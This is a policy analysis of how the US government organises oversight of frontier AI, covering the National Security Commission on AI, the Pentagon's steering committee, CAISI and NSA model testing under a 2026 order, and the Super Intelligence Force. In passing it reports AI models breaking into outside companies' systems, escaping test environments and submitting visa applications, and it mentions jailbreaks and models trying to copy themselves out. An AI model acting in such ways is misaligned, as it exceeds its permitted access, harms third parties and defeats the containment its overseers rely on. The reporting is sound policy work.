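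The first records came out in January 2020. By the end of February 2021 the commission had released fourteen batches, which EPIC lists on its page about the case. The April 2020 batch gave the public its first look inside the working groups. Another contained an internal report that described the consequences of China's AI surveillance as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. Later batches included emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore.

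The commission also opened its meetings to the public. The preface to NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report* lists five public sessions, with about 15 hours of deliberation streamed online, more than 2,500 pages of released records and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. The commissioners attributed this to their commitment to transparency, which gives them too much credit, because the government had fought in court to avoid much of this openness.

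Openness did not visibly harm the commission's work. The commissioners kept classified material secret, agreed on a final report and approved it on 1 March 2021, the month it was due. This is evidence that at least some planning for AI and national security can be done in public.

EPIC, one of the commission's critics, used the comment process to call for binding limits on the use of AI. The commissioners recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions, but they proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

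### Should AI companies have had seats?

Commissioners Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore worked for Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google respectively, all of which sell cloud computing. The commission later recommended that the Pentagon arrange computing and storage in advance with a pool of approved cloud providers. *Foundations of Future Defense*, a chapter of the commission's final report, called for at least $8 billion a year for AI research and development, when the Pentagon was spending about $1.5 billion on core AI.

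The objection applies even if everyone acted in good faith. A cloud executive can sincerely believe that the Pentagon needs more cloud computing, and may well be right. But outsiders can't tell whether the commissioners would have reached the same conclusion without the executives taking part, and for the first year outsiders couldn't watch the discussion.

The usual reply is that the expertise was in industry. In an update to Congress, NSCAI (2019) stressed its members' "broad and deep expertise in the private sector, academia, and government". The commissioners later judged that the Pentagon was far behind commercial companies in adopting AI. If they were right, a panel without people from those companies would have lacked some of the best-informed advice. The four executives were also a minority, and members from universities and research institutes backed the same report.

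Government ethics rules offered some protection, although disclosing a possible conflict of interest does not remove it. Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure form, but the public learned of it only in November 2020, through the lawsuit.

The reply is a better argument for listening to companies than for giving them votes. The commissioners took more than 100 briefings in their first year, so they could have heard from Oracle and Amazon without making their executives members. Members contribute more than witnesses, by arguing over drafts and spotting plans that won't work, but an unpaid technical adviser with no vote could do much of that. The problem is harder for AGI because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about the strongest unreleased models and also have the most to gain or lose from the government's plans.

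### A council for the country and a committee for the Pentagon

The final report recommended different leaders for the country's technology policy and the Pentagon's. For the country, the commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president. They had wanted a White House-led council for some time, and now they drafted an executive order for the President to sign.

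The draft in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) named sixteen members of the council. Only two, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, came from the Pentagon. The others included the attorney general and the secretaries of state, the treasury, commerce and energy. The council would write a national technology strategy every year, align agencies' budgets with it, and weigh security against economic interests. A new assistant to the President would run its staff, and a separate committee would bring in advisers from outside the federal government.

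The commission had a security mandate, and defence and intelligence leaders had chosen most of its members. It still wanted a civilian politician in charge, with the Pentagon taking part as one department among many. The commissioners had no obvious reason to weaken the Pentagon, so their choice is fairly strong evidence that national technology policy is too broad for a defence ministry to lead.

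The proposal is weaker evidence about AGI. The council would have dealt with every important new technology, including matters such as trade and investment that no one would expect generals to run. The draft also told the council to coordinate with the National Security Council on questions that were mainly about security, and AGI could easily be one of them. The vice president would not have gained much formal power either, because the council could not interfere with the departments' existing authority.

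The commissioners wanted a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology within the Pentagon. It would push the department to adopt new technology faster and align its priorities with those of the intelligence agencies.

### What became law

The commissioners sent Congress recommendations throughout their work, and some became law before the final report came out.

The steering committee was one of these. In 2020 the House proposed a version with three co-chairs: the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for intelligence, according to the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Lewis-Burke, a lobbying firm that follows research policy, credited the idea to NSCAI. The final act for fiscal 2021 dropped the co-chairs and listed seven Pentagon officials as members. It also made the committee optional, providing only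 that the defense secretary "may" establish it, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021).

A year later, Congress brought in the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216* gives the committee three joint chairs: the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. The last of these is from outside the Pentagon. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence could now set up the committee jointly, but they still did not have to. The provision lapsed on 1 October 2025.

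This history probably influenced section 1535, though the evidence is only that the two laws resemble each other and the timing fits. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman co-chair the new committee too, and five of the seven officials in the 2021 law have named seats on it. Both laws ask for a strategy, an assessment of adversaries' technology and a judgement about resources. Senator Rounds introduced his bill two months before the older provision lapsed. But Americans for Responsible Innovation traced the wording of section 1535 back only to bills from 2025, and anyone designing a senior Pentagon committee might well choose the same two chairs.

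The differences matter more for who controls the work. Congress made the new committee compulsory and required a report to legislators, whereas the old one would only have made recommendations to the officials who set it up. But Congress also removed the intelligence chair, the only leader who did not work for the defense secretary. That is a loss because the committee will depend heavily on outside agencies for intelligence on China.

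NSCAI also influenced how the Pentagon ran its AI office, then called the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Congress required the center's director to report directly to the deputy secretary for two years from January 2021, and gave the center an outside board. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that Representative James Langevin, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, credited both changes to the commission's advice. He described a board of directors "over" the center that mixed officials with outside experts, but the final law created a board of advisers made up of outsiders appointed by the defense secretary.

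The proposed White House council fared much worse. No president is known to have signed the draft order. The vice president is only a member of the Super Intelligence Force.

NSCAI had more success reorganising the Pentagon than putting a civilian council above it. The armed services committees draft the NDAA every year and had chosen four of the commissioners, so the commission's advice about the Pentagon could readily become law. The council needed a President willing to give the vice president a new role and a large staff. An independent commission on AGI would probably face the same difficulty unless Congress itself wrote the leadership arrangements into law.

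After NSCAI closed in October 2021, its leaders kept working together. *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, a report from SCSP, a private project on technology and security, lists Schmidt as chair of the project's advisory board and Work as a member. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became the project's chief executive. Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had put Schmidt on the commission, also joined the advisory board.

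### Outside advice inside the Pentagon

A defence ministry can also bring in outsiders without giving up control. The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to get advice from business and technology leaders. Its members included Schmidt, the businessman Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

The Pentagon took the board's advice to move to large-scale cloud computing, and in 2020 adopted its ethics principles for military AI, as Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* reports. The board also met in public, so it did not need secrecy to get defence leaders to listen.

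But the Pentagon could easily drop the advice it had accepted. Its AI strategy of January 2026 did not mention the ethics principles. In that strategy, the Pentagon told officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, which leaves companies less room to limit how the military uses their models.

In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the board with the Defense Science Board, a 70-year-old panel that mostly wrote technical reports and met in private, to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Its members include specialists in autonomy, weapons testing, hypersonics and neural networks. The announcement did not specify whether the new board would meet in public, and a Pentagon spokesperson did not answer when Washington Technology asked.

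The new board could give the Steering Committee some of the technical knowledge its members lack without opening the committee's meetings. A former senior defence official told Washington Technology that the board should study "all aspects of AI", including energy, ethics and the direction of research. The official also criticised the board for being entirely white and largely male, saying this would hurt its credibility with the public.

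## The dispute between the Commerce Department and the security agencies over testing AI models

Anyone planning for AGI needs to know what the strongest models can already do, and much of the best evidence comes from testing them before release. Until 2026 a civilian unit in the Commerce Department led this testing for the US government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate, classified process for testing how well models can hack, and gave the key decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a general who works for the defense secretary. Commerce kept its other testing, but officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing results.

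### CAISI and TRAINS

The Commerce unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025.

Security agencies took part in its work from early on. In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

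- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- the National Institutes of Health
- the Homeland Security Department and its cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)

By May 2026 more than ten agencies belonged to TRAINS. Their job was to pool experts and equipment, develop tests and look for dangers ranging from biological weapons to cyberattacks. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, leads TRAINS, and the Pentagon contributes. Commerce has no seat on the Pentagon's Steering Committee.

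CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so it depends on agreements. The institute had signed deals with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see everything a model could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and let staff from other agencies take part.

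According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the unit's director, Chris Fall, had only recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days.

By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but few of the results were public. NIST's pages show three reports under the CAISI name by that date: one on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated that November, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The total is higher if each model is counted separately, since the first report covered three DeepSeek models and compared them with four American ones. It is also higher if it includes the old Safety Institute's work, since the institute had published at least one joint test with its British counterpart.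 By any of these counts, CAISI was keeping most of its results private well before it was reportedly told to do so.

All three reports were about Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. American companies would probably have been slower to share unreleased products if CAISI were going to publish the results.

### Mythos and the quarrel of May 2026

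In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Until then, officials could treat model testing as a technical job for a standards agency. But Mythos could do some of the work of the NSA's hackers, and anyone who stole it could use it for the same work.

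The government had no settled way of deciding who should get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in late April the NSA and CAISI had access but CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, did not. The NSA's access was awkward because the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon had demanded to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and the company had refused. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with 70 organisations beyond the first 50.

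Commerce officials wanted testing to stay civilian. They argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if the intelligence agencies took over, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The first worry was plausible, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just punished an AI company over a contract dispute.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, runs the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. His office proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. It also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Either plan would have moved work away from Commerce.

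National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine models like Mythos before release. They had a good case on skill, because people who break into defended networks for a living are best placed to judge whether a model can do it. But that is a better argument for including the NSA than for putting it in charge. NSA staff already took part in TRAINS, and CAISI's agreements allowed classified work. In May, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, but he wanted Commerce to have a role too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

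Opponents of regulation did not much care which agency did the testing, because they thought any formal review would slow American companies down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly led the resistance to a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have given CAISI a formal mandate.

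The opponents prevailed at first. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. By then, staff had removed CAISI's announcement of its new agreements from NIST's website without being told why.

### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary scheme for developers to show their models to the government before release.

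| Office | Part in the testing |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build the classified tests and design the voluntary scheme |
| Director of the NSA | Decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| National cyber director and the President's science adviser | Advise on the design and on the NSA director's decision |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the design |

Commerce therefore has a smaller formal role than the Treasury, whose experience is mostly in protecting banks. The order requires the NSA director to consult certain officials before deciding what is covered. They include the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives, but nobody from Commerce.

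The extent of the director's power is not entirely clear. Read literally, the order lets the director set the threshold at which a model becomes covered, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the job as deciding which models meet the threshold. The difference may not matter much, because the tests are secret and few people outside government could challenge either decision.

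A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. If a company first shares a model with a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the review comes before that step, rather than in the 30 days before public release, as several news reports described it.

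All of this is voluntary for the companies, and the order rules out any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A President may not be able to go further alone. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says existing national security statutes offer "no obvious basis" for compelling a company to submit a model. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review. Sacks welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30, calling it a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

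However, companies cannot refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the NSA applies it using a classified test that developers cannot see or contest, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers and investors might still take it as a warning, and a company would struggle to show that the label was wrong.

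The tests and threshold in the new process cover only hacking, not biological weapons, AI that escapes human control or AI that speeds up AI research. The shift of authority was therefore narrower than many headlines suggested, though hacking was the ability that worried officials most in 2026.

In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, doubted that the chosen agencies could do the work. It reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader, and that the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million. The NSA had escaped deep cuts but had lost senior leaders in a political purge. The Brennan Center also found that the order did not cover what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the company and the government disagree about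 a danger. The center wanted Congress to set testing standards and make clear who was in charge.

Commerce, a civilian department, still had power over AI companies through export controls. On 12 June its export control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was the most forceful public act of AI oversight that month. The bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The order disrupted the work of the NSA, which Trump had just put at the centre of testing. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 before the administration lifted the restrictions.

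### The halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI could keep testing and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's article, added that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

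The officials were cautious because they feared that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's strengths could help someone choose which model to misuse. Publishing test questions also spoils the test, because companies can train their models on the questions, deliberately or not.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and accepted that advanced models could create serious security problems. But he asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's DeepSeek research, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company's models.

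The halt did not last long for Chinese models. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July. On 23 July, about six weeks after the reported instruction, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST's list of CAISI's work shows a later item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but no new report devoted to an American model since June.

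NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of how much a government can publish safely. It describes two tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

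Security managers can use those figures to judge the threat, and attackers can't learn any technique from them. Criminals can learn that Kimi K3's safeguards won't stop it from attempting an attack, but anyone could find that out by trying the model. There is a stronger case for secrecy about the tests themselves and about unreleased models, but it doesn't justify withholding every result. The administration seems to have accepted this, since it published this one.

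Outsiders could also check a secret process without seeing all of it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to assess the testing standards, and have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Experts with security clearances could then find mistakes in the classified tests, though the Pentagon would choose who checked its own agency.

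### The programme since August

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted an official as saying that it had met its deadline. But the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

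The White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Cairncross was promoting American open models at a security conference that same day. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after release but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

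Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not name any company that had joined the programme, and Defense One could not confirm that it was fully running. Kosiba was talking about using the models as well as testing their safety. In a separate directive in June, the White House had told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

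The NSA therefore judges how dangerous these models are and also wants to use them, partly for the abilities that make them dangerous. Its experience with those abilities makes it a better judge of hacking, but its interest in using the models gives it a reason to care more about its own access than about, say, whether a hospital has time to fix its software before a model comes out. CAISI has a weaker conflict of interest, though its parent department has a stake in the success of American companies.

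CAISI stayed active, and by October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order on vocabulary. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the unit's work with Scale AI on 600 questions about chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tried the questions on about 30 leading models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger. In November the unit asked for public comments by 22 February on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what a person can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

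However, control of the unit may have moved to the White House. In October The Information reported a plan to transfer three of the unit's senior officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the unit six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce.

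If that account is right, Cairncross was already one of the people running CAISI when he helped to stop its reports. In that case, the dispute involved the White House tightening its control over the testers as well as one department taking work from another. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is a defence official. Commerce lost influence to the NSA over hacking tests and to the President's staff over much of the rest.

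### Banks's letters on the gaps in voluntary testing

Senator Jim Banks sent the Pentagon questions for its Steering Committee in March. In May he wrote about model testing to the secretaries of the treasury, commerce and state, and to Cairncross and Kratsios, but not to the Pentagon. He asked what would happen if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, not to share a model or important security information (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He wanted the administration to consider when companies should have to report incidents, such as China stealing a model or a model trying to copy itself out of a company's systems. He also urged officials to look well beyond hacking, to military uses, loss of control and automated AI research.

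Three weeks later the June order left most of these questions unanswered. It covered hacking alone and did not require companies to report anything.

Banks wrote again on 5 August, this time only to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He argued that existing oversight could miss models that companies use only internally (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to finish a task. OpenAI did not realise its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into systems at three outside organisations.

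The order's wording supports him. A developer may ask about a model still under development, but the 30-day review depends on a plan to release it, so it need never start if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers. This gap matters especially for AGI, since a company that built such a system might well use it internally for months before releasing it. Banks asked how a "FINRA for AI" might deal with the gap. FINRA is the body through which the securities industry regulates its own brokers. An AI equivalent would be a form of civilian oversight, and it is striking that a senator so focused on China raised the idea with the Treasury.

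### The NSA's reported request on cryptography

The NSA's role became more visible in December. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank accounts and private messages. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused.

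The New York Times reported that the NSA made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA disputed such reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts may be partly compatible, since another office could have made the request, but the public can't yet tell who asked for what.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

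This is probably the best case for giving the NSA a leading role. Few other agencies could judge the mathematics and keep it secret, and the NSA then issued a public warning and upgrade instructions. It also counts against Commerce's prediction that companies would stop cooperating with intelligence agencies, since at least three companies came forward with some of their most sensitive results. However, a company that had watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic might have felt some pressure to do so.

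But the NSA also breaks codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. NIST sets the government's public encryption standards and has more reason to want the weakness fixed. The companies told both the NSA and the unit inside NIST, which gave each a chance to argue its side. If they had told only the NSA, officials who wanted a quick public fix would have had to rely on the NSA to tell them about the problem.

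VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the NSA's hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He thought this scrutiny had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of the director of national intelligence to lead the administration's new AI task force. If he is right, companies face something close to the approval process that the June order disclaims, without published rules or a known way to appeal. Some of those decisions may have been wise, but Congress and the public can't judge them because they have no list of the models or the reasons.

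## The Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, in a post on Truth Social. He put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating the federal government's work on AI. Clayton's remit covers computer security, biosecurity, consumers and churches, so it is far wider than that of the Pentagon's Steering Committee. But Congress did not create the force, which has no money or legal powers of its own.

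### The accord of 29 September

Part of the force's job is to implement a voluntary accord under which large AI companies would in effect police themselves. Several company heads signed it when Trump hosted them at the White House five days before the force was announced. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding"; it is one page long and has no penalties or timetable.

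Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). He is right that the accord gives officials little to enforce, but it may still have some legal use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead their customers, so it might have a case against a company that publicly signed a safety promise and then ignored it. That would depend on how specific the promise was, and the one-page accord has little room for detail.

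### Who leads the force

Three days before the announcement, Trump told Axios that he would soon name an AI czar. He instead named four people, with Clayton as chair and the other three as vice chairs. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how they divided the work at their first meeting.

| Leader | Main job | Task on the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Putting the accord into effect, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
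| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's research and technology chief | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Kupor's task is an odd fit, since his office manages the federal workforce and has no obvious expertise in power grids or water systems. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, and the White House was separately gaining influence over that department's model testers. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the testers had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

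According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the wider membership includes the vice president, the defense secretary, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former AI czar.

The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Wiles already played a large part in AI policy. She joined White House meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model in the spring, and reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that Trump adopted in his June order on model testing, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

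This is about the shortest reporting line a task force can have. Clayton can't give the treasury secretary orders, but he can take a disagreement to the two people who can settle it. The drawback is that nobody else has a right to see the findings. Congress required the Pentagon to send legislators its AGI report and publish the unclassified part, but Trump can keep the force's report to himself.

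It is less clear whether the force can keep its meetings private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts committees made up entirely of officials, but Sacks left his post as czar in March. If he is a full member without a permanent government job, a privacy group could argue, as EPIC did against the National Security Commission on AI, that the force must meet in public. Government lawyers might answer that the force does more than advise because it coordinates policy. Clayton could also try to use his office's national security exemption.

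### What the charter requires

The leaders adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October. They have 120 days to complete a report that sets out the risks and opportunities of AI and determines what the federal government should be responsible for.

They also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the study will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both beneficial and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability".

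The last of these matters most for AGI. Neither the June tests nor the Steering Committee's duties cover an American company that loses control of its own model, but the advisers could examine that case. The three areas do not include a forecast of when AGI might arrive or what it would do to the country, so the force seems to be planning mainly for the dangers of models that exist or soon will. The leaders have also passed some of the longer-term questions to others, including effects on workers and the economy, which will go to the Labor Department.

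A familiar objection to the choice of advisers is that several of them would be judging the risks of products that their own companies sell. Particle News' *white house names first 13 to rebooted science council* lists Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, the chip executive Lisa Su, the computer maker Michael Dell and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the first members. Safra Catz of Oracle, who was also on the National Security Commission on AI, is another.

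Sacks, who co-chairs the council with the President's science adviser, will lead the study. In May he reportedly led the resistance to 90-day government reviews of new models. He may well produce a fair account of the dangers, but people who want mandatory reviews have reason to doubt that he will recommend them. Because the council is a presidential advisory committee, the President must respond to Congress within a year if its report is public, which is a partial safeguard.

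The force does not seem to be considering new regulation. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026). Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and both can do so only under existing laws.

### Reporting incidents to the Pentagon's technology chief

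Michael has the most concrete task, which is to review and develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The June order left out incident reporting, which Senator Banks had raised in May.

That week, the leaders were already warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to The Next Web, their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

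Prompt reporting would help only with incidents that a company notices. OpenAI, for example, recognised the break-in by its own model days after Hugging Face did. A good reporting system would therefore need to accept warnings from victims as well as from AI companies, and might need to set standards for how closely companies monitor their own models.

Michael's role also gives the Pentagon a foothold in civilian oversight. The White House said the charter established the force for 120 days. If the force closes in February, a permanent office will have to run the reporting system. Michael's office would be the easiest choice because it would have designed the system. Companies would then report to the Defense Department on failures that mostly affect civilians, without anyone having openly decided that they should. The cyber defence agency, CISA, would be a better choice to handle reports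 of hacks and breaches if it had the staff.

### What it lacks

Stan describes the force as having no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. Its leaders have not announced any power to inspect a model or delay its release. Testing under the June order is still voluntary, and the NSA's director decides which models it covers.

The leaders do have the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael has a say in which technology the Pentagon develops. The force can therefore get a company's attention even without a statute. But the arrangement depends on its members and on Trump's interest. Trump could disband the force with another post, whereas a statute protects the Steering Committee until the end of 2027.

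### Ferguson's investigation

Ferguson is investigating some of the companies the force has to work with. According to Stan, he opened an FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. He was also present when the companies signed the accord. In early October the FTC was expected to send formal demands within weeks.

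Suppose an engineer at Anthropic finds that a model has got out of a test environment again. The force wants the company to tell Michael immediately, but Michael works alongside Ferguson, who could use the report as evidence. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to report as little and as late as possible, so the force would learn less about the incidents it most needs to understand.

Having Ferguson there has some value, though, because the accord has no penalties. Without an enforcer, the leaders' warning about late notification would have almost no force. Clayton could reduce the conflict by limiting what the FTC may do with incident reports, or by getting Ferguson to promise leniency to companies that report quickly. Either would be better than leaving companies to guess how the FTC will use their reports.

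### Why an intelligence chief?

The force does not fit either side of the usual argument about who should plan for AGI. Defence and intelligence officials hold two of its four leading posts, and the heads of a consumer protection agency and a personnel office hold the others. Clayton's post is neither a defence job nor an ordinary civilian one. All four leaders answer to an elected president, so civilian control of the military is not in question, but it is unusual for an intelligence director to lead work on the economy and consumer protection. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, described Clayton's new role as leading "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions".

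Some arguments for the force don't explain why it should be under the director of national intelligence. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, supported the force in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thought the United States should lead in identifying new threats and safety risks from AI, and that self-regulation can work but needs the government's involvement. A commerce secretary could also lead a force for those purposes.

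A better reason for Clayton to chair the force is his access to information. VandeHei linked Trump's choice to the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models. Clayton can see what the intelligence agencies know about those models and about China's, whereas a chair from a civilian department would have to ask for that information.

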